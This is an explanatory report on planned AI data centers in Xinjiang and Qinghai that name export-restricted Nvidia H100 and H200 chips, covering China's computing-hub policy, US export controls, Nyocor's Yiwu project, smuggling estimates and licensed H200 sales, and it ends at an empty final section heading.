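# AI data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai outside China's eight national computing hubs

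## The eight designated hubs and the restricted chips

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in new data centers in the country's western deserts. It was illegal to sell these chips to China without a US license. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data center projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, a trade-press summary of the Bloomberg investigation.

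Xinjiang is an autonomous region in China's far northwest, and Qinghai is the plateau province to its southeast. Neither is among the eight national computing hubs that the central government has designated under Eastern Data Western Computing (东数西算), its program to serve computing demand in the east from data centers in the energy-rich west. Chinese rules on where to build data centers and US rules on who may buy the chips both affect the projects. The US rules apply to all of China, so a site inside a hub would have needed a license for the same chips.

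### The program and its hubs

The program responds to a mismatch between demand and resources. Around 80% of the data centers in use were in or near populous, prosperous cities with heavy internet traffic, according to *东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (环球网 [Huanqiu], 2023). Land, power and upkeep cost more there, while the west has spare renewable energy and a cooler climate. *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* (Stokols, 2025) traces the idea to Guizhou, a poor southwestern province with abundant hydropower, which began courting cloud companies in 2014.

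In May 2021 four national agencies, led by the National Development and Reform Commission (the main planning body), issued an implementation plan for computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, which named the eight hubs. Construction under the program started in 2022, by which time the agencies had also chosen ten data center clusters, the specific areas within the hubs where large facilities should go.

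| Hub | Data center clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu; the demonstration zone where Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang meet |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

The first four hubs have many local users and were meant to balance computing against scarce land and power. The last four were meant to take work from across the country that doesn't need an instant answer, such as offline analysis and backup storage. The National Data Administration, which now helps run the program, said in a People's Daily (人民日报) interview, *促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), that both training and running AI models are among the tasks that can tolerate delay and move west.

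Large data centers in China must pass an energy review before construction, and under the 2021 plan the central agencies would try to find energy quotas for qualifying projects inside a hub's cluster. The agencies would also place internet exchange points and direct connections to the national backbone around the hubs, and give hubs priority for policy trials and pilot projects. These advantages do not guarantee customers, and Stokols found the results mixed as of March 2025. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Zhangjiakou, which already had cloud businesses, kept attracting investment, while the more remote sites in Gansu and Ningxia were still relatively undeveloped.

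Xinjiang and Qinghai were not on the 2021 list, and the list has not grown since. In October 2026, CCTV News (央视新闻) still listed eight hubs and described each in *视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长*. It mentioned Xinjiang only in the passage on Chengdu-Chongqing, as a place where Chongqing sends data for model training.

In August 2026 the industry ministry named 17 provinces, regions and cities as nodes for connecting and trading computing power. Zhang (张, 2026), in *陕西拿下“算力新牌照*, stresses that this system is different from the hubs. Xinjiang and Qinghai are not on that list either. Xinjiang is a national pilot region for planning computing and electricity together, but Zhao and Zhu (赵 and 朱, 2026), in *疆算入渝”算力交付暨中国移动-阿里云智算中心项目开工活动在新疆哈密举行*, mention this status alongside Chongqing's place among the hubs and do not treat the two as equivalent.

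### Building outside the hubs

Central policy discouraged large data centers outside the hubs but did not forbid them. Under the 2021 plan, other regions should build data centers mainly for local business, at a moderate scale, and improve their network links to the nearest hub. The agencies also kept the option of adding hubs later.

They tightened this within months, in a plan on green data centers and 5G networks, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*. Dunn (2021), in *Beijing warning over data center construction*, dates its publication to early December 2021. "In principle" (原则上), new large and very large data centers were to be built inside the hub clusters, and local governments were not to offer land or tax breaks to new data centers outside the hubs. The phrase is common in Chinese regulation and leaves room for exceptions, but the rule on tax breaks still took away one of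 the main ways poor regions attract investors.

All of Gansu counts as a hub, but in applying the policy, the Gansu government office (甘肃省人民政府办公厅) told its cities and counties in *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营若干措施的通知* (2022) to withhold such breaks from new data centers outside the Qingyang cluster. The notice set the threshold for a "large" facility at 3,000 standard racks, or 7.5 megawatts at 2.5 kilowatts a rack. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site would count as large at roughly 6,000 H100s.

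The implementation opinion of December 2023 (发改数据〔2023〕1779号) was the most firmly worded so far. Five central bodies issued it, and the National Data Administration told People's Daily that it would strengthen the "rigid constraint" of the program's layout and steer new computing power of all kinds toward the hubs. The numerical target was looser, with the hubs to hold more than 60% of new computing power by the end of 2025, as Xinhua reported in *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). That leaves room for up to 40% of new capacity elsewhere, which would make little sense if building elsewhere were illegal. The officials also said they would consider widening the areas that count as hubs.

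In July 2024 the central government repeated the 60% target and the phrase "rigid constraint" in an action plan on low-carbon data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, but it then instructed only that large new data centers should go to the hub clusters as a matter of priority. The plan comes closest to a prohibition in a rule on underused data centers, which applies both inside and outside the hubs. A city should in principle plan no more large data centers if its existing ones have been running for at least a year and less than half of their racks are in use. Underuse was a problem in the west, where the December 2021 plan had put data center utilization at 30% and aimed for more than 50% by 2025.

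So a company that proposed a large AI data center in Xinjiang or Qinghai in late 2024 was going against a stated national preference but not breaking a ban, and it could not count on the quotas and tax breaks that a hub might offer. A county or prefecture could approve a project because it wanted the investment, so the 39 local approvals are weak evidence that anyone in Beijing had endorsed the projects, let alone their choice of chips.

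The policy has outlasted its 2025 deadline. In a June 2026 notice, *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知*, Shanghai's data bureau and communications regulator (上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局) still cited the 2023 opinion as a basis for their own work. China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 also continues the program.

### What the chips do, and why the number in one place matters

The H100 and H200 are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a large language model consists mostly of such calculations. The model predicts the next piece of a text, software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, and this repeats over trillions of words. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory (141 gigabytes compared with 80), which helps with large models.

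Meta reported in 2024 that training the largest of its Llama 3 models took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, on up to 16,000 H100s. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the number format used for such training, and in practice it might reach 40% of that. At that rate, the training would take about 3,000 years on one chip and about 70 days on 16,000.

That only works if the chips can exchange data quickly. Each chip processes part of the text or holds part of the model, and the chips must combine their results at every step before starting the next, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. This is why developers prefer to put thousands of them in one building or campus, and why 115,000 chips scattered over dozens of small sites would be much less useful for training than the same number side by side. Answering users' questions is easier to spread out, since a single server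 or a small group of them can handle each request. According to RCR Wireless, about 70% of the computing power in the Xinjiang and Qinghai plans was to sit in a single compound. That share of the 115,000 chips would be around 80,000, or five times as many as Meta used.

The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* predicted that Chinese AI startups such as DeepSeek would train language models there. But its headline is wrong that China had secured the chips. The article describes chips that companies planned to install, and raises doubts about whether China could obtain them.

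### The US license requirement

The US Commerce Department first restricted chips of this class by a general rule in October 2022. Sellers needed a license to send a chip to China if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. The department measured performance by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles, and set the limit at 4,800. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit.

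Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls too. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to stay below the new limits, but in April 2025 the US government required a license for that chip as well. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments.

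The trade press often calls these rules a ban. *China plots desert AI hub with 115,000 Nvidia chips*, by Chang and Li, describes both the H100 and the H200 as under a US export ban since 2022. The rules actually required a license, and they applied to the H200 only once Nvidia introduced it in 2023. In practice this differed little from a ban, because the department generally presumed that it would refuse applications for Chinese buyers, and by July 2025 it had granted no license for either chip. The US government did not change its terms for H200 sales until December 2025, about a year after the local approvals in Xinjiang and Qinghai.

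Being inside a hub did not exempt a data center from the chip restrictions, but restricted chips may have reached the hubs anyway. A private data center executive told Stokols in 2024 that his firm had set up a subsidiary in "Qinyang", presumably Gansu's Qingyang cluster. Stokols thought the subsidiary was likely being used to train AI models on restricted Nvidia chips. This evidence consists of one unnamed source and a guess about use, so it cannot show how common the practice was. Still, it is a reason not to assume that companies chose Xinjiang because restricted chips were kept out of the hubs.

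### Converting petaflops into chips

Chinese officials and companies often give the size of an AI data center in petaflops, usually written P, rather than in chips. One petaflop is a quadrillion (10¹⁵) calculations a second. IBM's Roadrunner, which filled nearly 300 equipment racks, became the first supercomputer to sustain that speed on a standard test in 2008, as Yan (闫, 2026) recounts in *What is a petaflop worth?*. A single high-end AI chip is now rated at a similar speed, but with less precise arithmetic.

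Precision here means the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. With fewer bits, the chip calculates faster but rounds more coarsely. An H100 delivers about 1 petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and about 2 petaflops in 8-bit, so a data center of 24,000 petaflops would need roughly 24,000 H100s if its capacity was measured in 16-bit and 12,000 if it was measured in 8-bit. Both rates are for "dense" arithmetic, which processes every number. Nvidia also advertises rates twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. Using the higher 8-bit rate, about 4 petaflops, would give an estimate of only 6,000 chips for the same data center.

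Chinese usage helps somewhat in choosing between these. Shenzhen's plan for 2024–2025, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, measures AI computing in 16-bit arithmetic, general computing in 32-bit and supercomputing in 64-bit. Shanghai's economy and information technology commission, 上海市经济和信息化委员会, also set its target for AI computing in 16-bit petaflops. So 16-bit is the better first guess for an AI data center in Xinjiang, which works out to about one H100 per petaflop. It is still a guess if the source does not state the precision, and an official glossary of data center terms, *名词解释*, defines computing power without mentioning precision.

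The conversion also assumes that the chips are H100s. Huawei's AI chips can supply the same petaflops, though more are needed if each chip is slower, and CCTV News describes the Qingyang cluster as built mainly on Chinese chips. A capacity figure for a Xinjiang site can therefore give a rough upper limit on how many H100s the site might hold, but showing that it holds any requires a named chip model.

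## What the project filings and a site visit showed

Reporters found named chip models in the paperwork for dozens of planned data centers, and Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions* is the main public account of those documents. The reporters worked from investment approvals, tenders and company filings. One of them then traveled to coordinates in Yiwu County, in the Hami area of eastern Xinjiang. (This Yiwu, 伊吾, is a desert county, not the trading city of Yiwu, 义乌, near the east coast.)

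The three kinds of document commit companies to different degrees. An investment approval is a local government's registration of a project based on the investor's own description, and it does not prove that the investor has bought equipment or found a supplier. A tender is a buyer's published request for bids, so it shows what the buyer wants but not what a seller delivered. Filings by listed companies are stronger evidence because the directors are legally liable for false statements, though a filing about a plan only has to describe the plan accurately.

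Bloomberg estimated that the 39 projects approved in late 2024 would need more than 14,000 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. A standard H100 or H200 server holds eight chips, so 115,000 chips would fill about 14,400 servers. The two totals agree, but this is not independent confirmation because one probably comes from the other.

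Most of these projects were still only plans when Bloomberg looked. RCR Wireless reported that by June 2025 at least seven of the 39 were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. A tender win means only that a customer had agreed to rent computing power from the site, which may not have had any chips.

Bloomberg found no explanation in the documents of how the companies would get the chips, and the companies and officials it asked declined to comment. It also said it had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 restricted chips or could do so, or that smaller numbers already in the country had gone to centralized sites. Some coverage omitted this caveat. For example, AleksandarK wrote in *China Plans to Deploy 115,000 NVIDIA AI GPUs Across 36 Data Centers* that the chips came mainly from third-party suppliers.

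### The compound in Yiwu County

Bloomberg visited Yiwu and confirmed that construction was under way at a data center site on the edge of the Gobi Desert. A large solar power tower stood in the area. Eight data center operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then canceled at short notice.

A visitor outside could not have learned much more, because data centers are mostly windowless and a hall full of H100s looks the same from the road as one full of Huawei chips or empty racks. But some of the county's computing power was in use by then. Later in July 2025, the cooling supplier Envicool (英维克) announced that the second phase of a Yiwu computing cluster was running, with 250 racks and 7,000 petaflops.

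According to Tom's Hardware, the compound that was to hold about 70% of the planned computing power is in Yiwu, and that share equals 80,500 chips. This conversion works if Bloomberg's 70% refers only to H100s and H200s. If it also covers Chinese chips in some of the projects, the number of Nvidia chips planned for the compound could be higher or lower.

Only some of the 39 projects are in Yiwu, but probably more than one. Tom's Hardware treats the compound as one state-owned data center and counts 38 projects elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the eight operators that Bloomberg contacted in the county. RCR Wireless wrote that Bloomberg had not named the compound, and pointed instead to a computing center that the Xinjiang government had announced for Urumqi, the regional capital. That is a separate plan, and Urumqi is more than 500 kilometers west of Yiwu.

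If 80,500 of the chips were to go to Yiwu, about 34,500 remain for all the other sites, including sites elsewhere in Xinjiang. Qinghai's share is therefore below 30%, possibly far below. Neither Tom's Hardware nor RCR Wireless gives a separate count for Qinghai or names a project there, so all the evidence about particular sites is from Xinjiang.

### Other tenders for the same chips

In December 2025 Reuters published a review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers that mention the H200, and NDTV's *Explained* (2025) carried the review in full. It gives a rough idea of how the Xinjiang plans compared with demand elsewhere in China.

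| Buyer or project | Region | Nvidia chips sought | Other AI chips sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urumqi Jiangsuan (June 2025) | Xinjiang | More than 8,000 H200s and 12,000 RTX 4090s | 4,500 servers with Huawei Ascend 910C chips |
| Burqin County project (October 2024) | Xinjiang | 100 servers with H100s or H200s | 1,000 servers with Chinese chips |
| Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology (October 2025) | Hubei | 128 H200 servers | None reported |
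| Company owned by Binhai County (July 2025) | Jiangsu | 384 H200s in 48 servers | None reported |
| Air Force Medical University (August 2025) | Shaanxi | 8 H200s | None reported |
| State-run AI institute in Hefei (June 2025) | Anhui | 8 H200s | None reported |

Outside Xinjiang, the largest of these orders was for about 1,000 chips, and the universities and institutes wanted a server or two. The Urumqi tender was for more than 8,000 H200s. It also included 12,000 RTX 4090s, gaming cards that the US restricted in October 2023.

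The Urumqi numbers are hard to reconcile. The company described a hub of 20,000 petaflops. An Ascend 910C is rated at about 0.8 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so if each of the 4,500 Huawei servers held eight of them, those servers alone would supply nearly 29,000. The company may have been listing alternatives, or counting petaflops in some other way. Either way, the tender is not a reliable list of what the building will contain.

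Planners in Burqin, in northern Xinjiang, budgeted 1.86 billion yuan for a center in which only about one server in eleven would use Nvidia chips, so these were not all Nvidia projects. They unveiled the center in the same quarter as the 39 approvals. Bloomberg may therefore have already counted its roughly 800 Nvidia chips, so the Reuters figures should not be added to the 115,000.

Reuters concluded that the grey market was already supplying H200s to Chinese buyers. The academic sources support this best because they describe chips that people had. Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities reported training a model on four H200s, and a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised a laboratory with eight. This is good evidence that buyers obtained the chips in small lots, but the evidence for thousands at one site consists of plans.

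### What became of Nyocor's project

Tenders are usually hard to follow through to delivery. Nyocor (金开新能), a wind and solar company controlled by the city of Tianjin, is an exception because it is listed in Shanghai and has to report on its business. RCR Wireless noted that it was the only company Bloomberg named.

Nyocor planned to install 625 H100 servers (5,000 chips) in Yiwu, starting with 250 servers (2,000 chips). AleksandarK gave about 2,000 chips as the total for all 625 servers, but that figure covers only the first phase.

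The company set up a subsidiary in Yiwu in December 2024. In January 2025 the subsidiary signed a contract with Infinigence (无问芯穹), a Beijing startup that rents out computing power and makes software for running AI models on different brands of chip. Infinigence agreed to rent computing power in two phases and to pay 69.12 million yuan for 12 months of the first. On August 4, 2025, less than a month after the Bloomberg article, Nyocor announced in a progress notice that it had installed and tested the first cluster of servers and handed it over to the customer.

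The following spring, Nyocor (金开新能) reported in its *2025 年年度报告* (2026) that the first phase had passed its acceptance checks and was operating at 2,000 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. That is almost exactly what 250 H100 servers would deliver. Nyocor thus finished the first phase at the planned size, and the computing power is in use. But neither the August notice nor the annual report's account of the launch identifies the chips, so they may not be H100s.

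金开新能's *关于子公司 2026 年 6 月提供担保的公告* (2026), a notice about loan guarantees, lists the Yiwu subsidiary's total assets as 510.6 million yuan at the end of 2025, or about 2 million yuan per server if divided among 250 servers. The Hubei project in the Reuters review was to cost 307 million yuan for 128 H200 servers, or about 2.4 million each. So the Yiwu subsidiary had spent roughly what 250 Nvidia servers might cost, although its assets presumably include other equipment, and Chinese servers with the same total capacity could also be expensive.

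The rent, however, looks low for H100s. If Infinigence rented all 2,000 petaflops, it paid about 2,900 yuan per petaflop a month, which for an H100 comes to less than 60 US cents an hour. H100s commonly rented for around $2 an hour or more on the international market in 2025. Either the chips were less desirable than H100s, Nyocor gave a steep discount, or much of the cluster stood idle, but the accounts don't show which.

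The monthly rent under the contract is 5.76 million yuan, or about 5.43 million before 6% value-added tax. The subsidiary's revenue was 27.17 million yuan in 2025, which equals five months of rent before tax, and 16.30 million in the first quarter of 2026, which equals three months. It had therefore earned nothing from a second phase by the end of March 2026. Its total assets fell slightly during that quarter, so it is unlikely to have bought the other 375 servers by then.

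The subsidiary lost 2.2 million yuan in 2025 and 4.3 million in the first quarter of 2026, and its liabilities exceeded its assets. In June 2026, another Nyocor company guaranteed up to 332 million yuan of new bank loans to the subsidiary. Nyocor said the guarantee was for daily operating needs, and the loans could as easily refinance old debt as fund expansion.

### Why a company might name chips it could not legally buy

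US rules restrict the sale of H100s to Chinese companies, but Chinese law did not forbid those companies to own them. A company could therefore name the chip in a public document without admitting to an offense in China, which partly explains why the plans mention it.

It could also have named a legal Nvidia chip. Until April 2025 companies in China could buy the weaker H20 without a US license, and Tom's Hardware infers from the choice of H100s and H200s that the operators needed the extra performance. This is plausible, but the fact that officials and companies measure these projects in petaflops may be enough to explain the choice. An H20 supplies about 0.15 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so Nyocor's first phase would have needed about 13,500 H20s instead of 2,000 H100s. A planner with a large petaflop target and a limited budget for buildings would naturally list the faster chip.

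*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) offers several possible explanations for why Western technology keeps appearing in Chinese data center documents. New systems may have to work with older Western equipment, or with products that remain the global standard. Buyers of restricted chips may expect the rules to loosen, or expect to get around them by smuggling. Kondi mostly attributes these calculations to the Chinese state, but the Xinjiang plans came from individual companies and local governments, whose reasons may have been more mundane.

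Kondi's own search also shows how much a researcher's conclusions depend on which documents they find. For C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates security issues through public records, Kondi searched about 420,000 projects approved by authorities in Xinjiang for mentions of data centers. All the chips identified in the documents were below the export control threshold. One contract, for a system to monitor students at a vocational school, listed an Nvidia gaming card and an AMD one as alternatives. These findings are compatible with Bloomberg's because Kondi's search could have missed AI projects. It used the ordinary Chinese term for a data center, 数据中心, while AI projects often use 智算中心 ("intelligent computing center"), as Nyocor's does.

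The expectation of looser rules proved partly correct. In January 2026 the US began to review license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, under the policy in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). A company that had planned in late 2024 to use H200s now had a possible legal way to get them, subject to security conditions.

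The grey market was the other route, and only a small part of it appears in procurement records. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It considers this an undercount because it counted only chips named in the documents. A buyer who wants to hide a purchase can leave out the model, so the absence of H100s from delivery records is weak evidence that none were delivered.

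Local incentives gave companies another reason to propose big projects. Officials in Xinjiang offered investors a 20% discount on electricity, and some places also gave companies that built computing capacity the right to build power stations. Nyocor had announced an earlier project in Changji, near Urumqi, in October 2024. Tang reported in *Nyocor to Spend USD64 Million on AI Computing Power Center* that local policy there allowed 400 megawatts of new wind or solar power for every 500 petaflops of computing a company built.

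The Changji center was to reach 5,000 petaflops, which would have entitled Nyocor to 4,000 megawatts. At the end of 2023, its grid-connected power stations totaled 4,480 megawatts. Nyocor earns its money by selling electricity, so the entitlement could have been worth more than the computing, which the company expected to bring in at most 100 million yuan a year. It is unclear whether Yiwu offered the same terms. As Tang describes the Changji policy, the reward depended on petaflops, not the brand of chip, so a developer could have planned for Nvidia chips, installed Huawei ones and still received it.

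## Where the chips could come from

The planning documents list H100s and H200s but no supplier. Companies in China could get the chips on the grey market or, from 2026, buy H200s under a US license. Prosecutors, researchers and Nvidia have released figures on both sources since Bloomberg published its article.

### Restricted chips already in China

Bloomberg asked more than a dozen people about the plans, including some familiar with US investigations into unlicensed exports and some familiar with the Chinese black market. *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul* (2025), a summary of the investigation, reports that none had heard of a plan to concentrate so many chips in Xinjiang. They all thought China had some restricted chips, but doubted that a covert network could deliver so many unnoticed. Two former senior Biden administration officials estimated that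 China had about 25,000 restricted chips. One of them said that was enough for only one medium-sized data center, The Asia Business Daily reported.

If the officials were right, the total number of these chips in China was less than a quarter of the 115,000 in the plans and less than a third of the 80,500 apparently meant for Yiwu.

Researchers have estimated much higher numbers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases, and estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then projected the CNAS figure through 2025. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also runs to the end of 2025.

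Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the total in two ways. It first listed public allegations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains outside China, then adjusted the figure down for false claims and chips that never arrived, and up for undetected cases. Its central assumption was that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade, but it allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers inside China by a range of plausible yearly sales per seller. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with different random values for the uncertain inputs, then combined the results.

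| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former US officials | In China by mid-2025 | About 25,000 chips | None given |
| CNAS | Smuggled in 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled in 2024–2025 | 378,000 chips | 191,000 to 1.01 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled in 2024–2025 | 466,000 chips | 211,000 to 1.09 million |

The three research estimates support each other less than the table suggests, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI used the CNAS assumptions about sellers. The ranges are also very wide, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

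Only some of the smuggled chips were the kinds listed in the Xinjiang and Qinghai plans. Epoch AI estimated that H100s and H200s made up about 83% of them in 2024 and roughly half in 2025, when Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips made up much of the rest. Applying those shares to its median counts gives about 280,000 H100s and H200s over the two years. By this estimate, China had enough of them to fill the plans, but the projects would have needed two of every five.

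Buyers would also have had to gather the chips from a market where most orders were small. One seller told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. One order that large could have filled Nyocor's first phase, but the whole Yiwu compound would have needed about 40 of them.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia said that data centers built with smuggled products are not scalable or efficient, RCR Wireless reported. Frequent chip failures in large clusters support this claim. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and traced more than half of them to the GPUs. A buyer outside the authorized channels cannot count on Nvidia for repairs or replacements, which is a much bigger problem for a compound with 80,500 chips than for a laboratory with eight. But Nvidia had an interest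 in playing down smuggling, since evidence of it strengthens the case for tighter controls on its sales.

Buyers without a better alternative may accept the extra downtime, and they seem willing to pay more. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person quoted in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

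At this scale, cost may be the more serious obstacle. Yiwu's share of the chips would fill about 10,000 servers. At the late-2025 price, those servers would have cost around 20 billion yuan, more than ten times the budget for the entire Burqin center. A year later, they would have cost more than 60 billion. An operator that had not bought its chips by the end of 2025 would have faced much higher grey-market prices in 2026.

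### Prosecutions and testimony

The largest US chip-smuggling case became public in March 2026, when authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes the allegation that he and two colleagues diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this equals about 80,000 chips, half of them Blackwells. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that $510 million worth of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. At the same average price, that would be about 16,000 chips.

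If the allegations are true, the former officials' estimate of 25,000 was probably far too low, since one scheme delivered almost two-thirds of that number in two months. The allegations also weaken the argument that no network could handle such volumes. Super Micro's alleged total is close to the number of chips planned for Yiwu. But the servers allegedly went to China through brokers, and there is no sign that the brokers sent them all to one place.

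The other cases are smaller or less certain:

- Later in March 2026, US authorities arrested three people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, according to BISI.
- A plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's checks at its sites accounted for only about 86,000. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 in its list of possible diversions. A gap in an inventory does not prove that the chips went to China.

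The diversion cases on Epoch AI's list total about 157,000 chips. By its estimates of the mix in each case, around half were Blackwells and nearly 80,000 were H100s, H200s or chips of similar speed. So even if every allegation is true and every chip arrived, the known cases would supply roughly enough chips for Yiwu but not enough for all 39 projects. Courts had not yet tested most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

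Epoch AI does not name any buyer in Xinjiang or Qinghai. This is only weak evidence that the projects there did not receive smuggled chips, because US prosecutors have to prove that a shipment broke export law and can often do so without identifying the data center that received it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. The written testimony gave no volumes and did not mention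 Xinjiang or Qinghai.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also raised reports that Chinese developers were using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). When Epoch AI reviewed US rules in April 2026, they generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, with some restrictions. A company that can rent chips abroad has less reason to pay grey-market prices for chips to use in Xinjiang or Qinghai.

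### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the value. By May 2026 the Commerce Department, which now reviewed applications case by case, had approved about ten buyers.

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and that the department had approved more than 879,000. The approved total is over seven times the number of chips in the Xinjiang and Qinghai plans.

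Few of the chips arrived, mainly because the Chinese government held them back. In January it allowed Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to order some 400,000 H200s, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. But each purchase also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). In mid-July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had shipped (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

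Deliveries picked up a little over the summer. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s. The US had licensed up to 100,000 for each buyer, but Beijing wanted most of them kept off the mainland, and regulators pointed the companies to Hong Kong. In early November, Reuters' sources said about 600,000 H200s were in storage there and several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne. If "several" means three to five, these companies together had 30,000 to 50,000 chips on the mainland, fewer than the plans called for in Yiwu alone.

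On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending October 25. Her forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. The halt came a day after the US issued new export rules, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

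At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, the quarter's sales would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. This is more than the reported deliveries to the mainland, so many of the chips sold were probably among those in Hong Kong. The halt does not affect chips already in Hong Kong, and Beijing could still allow them into the mainland.

The approved buyers are not an obvious source for the 39 projects. Press reports name Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com as approved buyers, but not Nyocor. Since the US approved particular customers, a buyer presumably could not resell its chips to an operator in Yiwu, but it could install them in a data center it rented there. Alibaba's cloud business has begun a computing center with China Mobile in Hami, the area that includes Yiwu, though this does not show which chips the center will use.

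These companies also have little reason to split their H200s between distant sites, since each has only about 10,000 on the mainland. The National Development and Reform Commission, which decides on each purchase, also leads the program that steers large data centers into the hubs. A company applying to import chips for a site outside the hubs would be asking the commission for two exceptions, one for the import and one for the location.

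### China's limits on foreign chips

In November 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese government had told new data center projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

The government did not publish such a rule, but its later decisions are consistent with one. MERICS found that the government was directing technology companies and data centers to buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon, and was letting only a few important AI developers have H200s. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials might allow fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, and that they wanted companies to use these for training and to prefer Chinese chips for running finished models.

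From late 2025, the instruction as reported would rule out most of the Nvidia chips planned for a state-owned compound in Yiwu. It would apply to both smuggled and licensed chips, so the change in US policy a month later would not have helped. Nyocor finished its first phase before the report but apparently had not yet equipped the second. The city of Tianjin controls Nyocor, and if that counts as state funding, the second phase would probably have to use Chinese chips.

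Some sites may have escaped the rule. The projects were at different stages, private operators may have had no state money, and local officials who wanted the investment had little reason to enforce the rule strictly. Still, the operators of a large state-backed site would find it hard to hide tens of thousands of foreign chips from the government.

### What each route could have supplied

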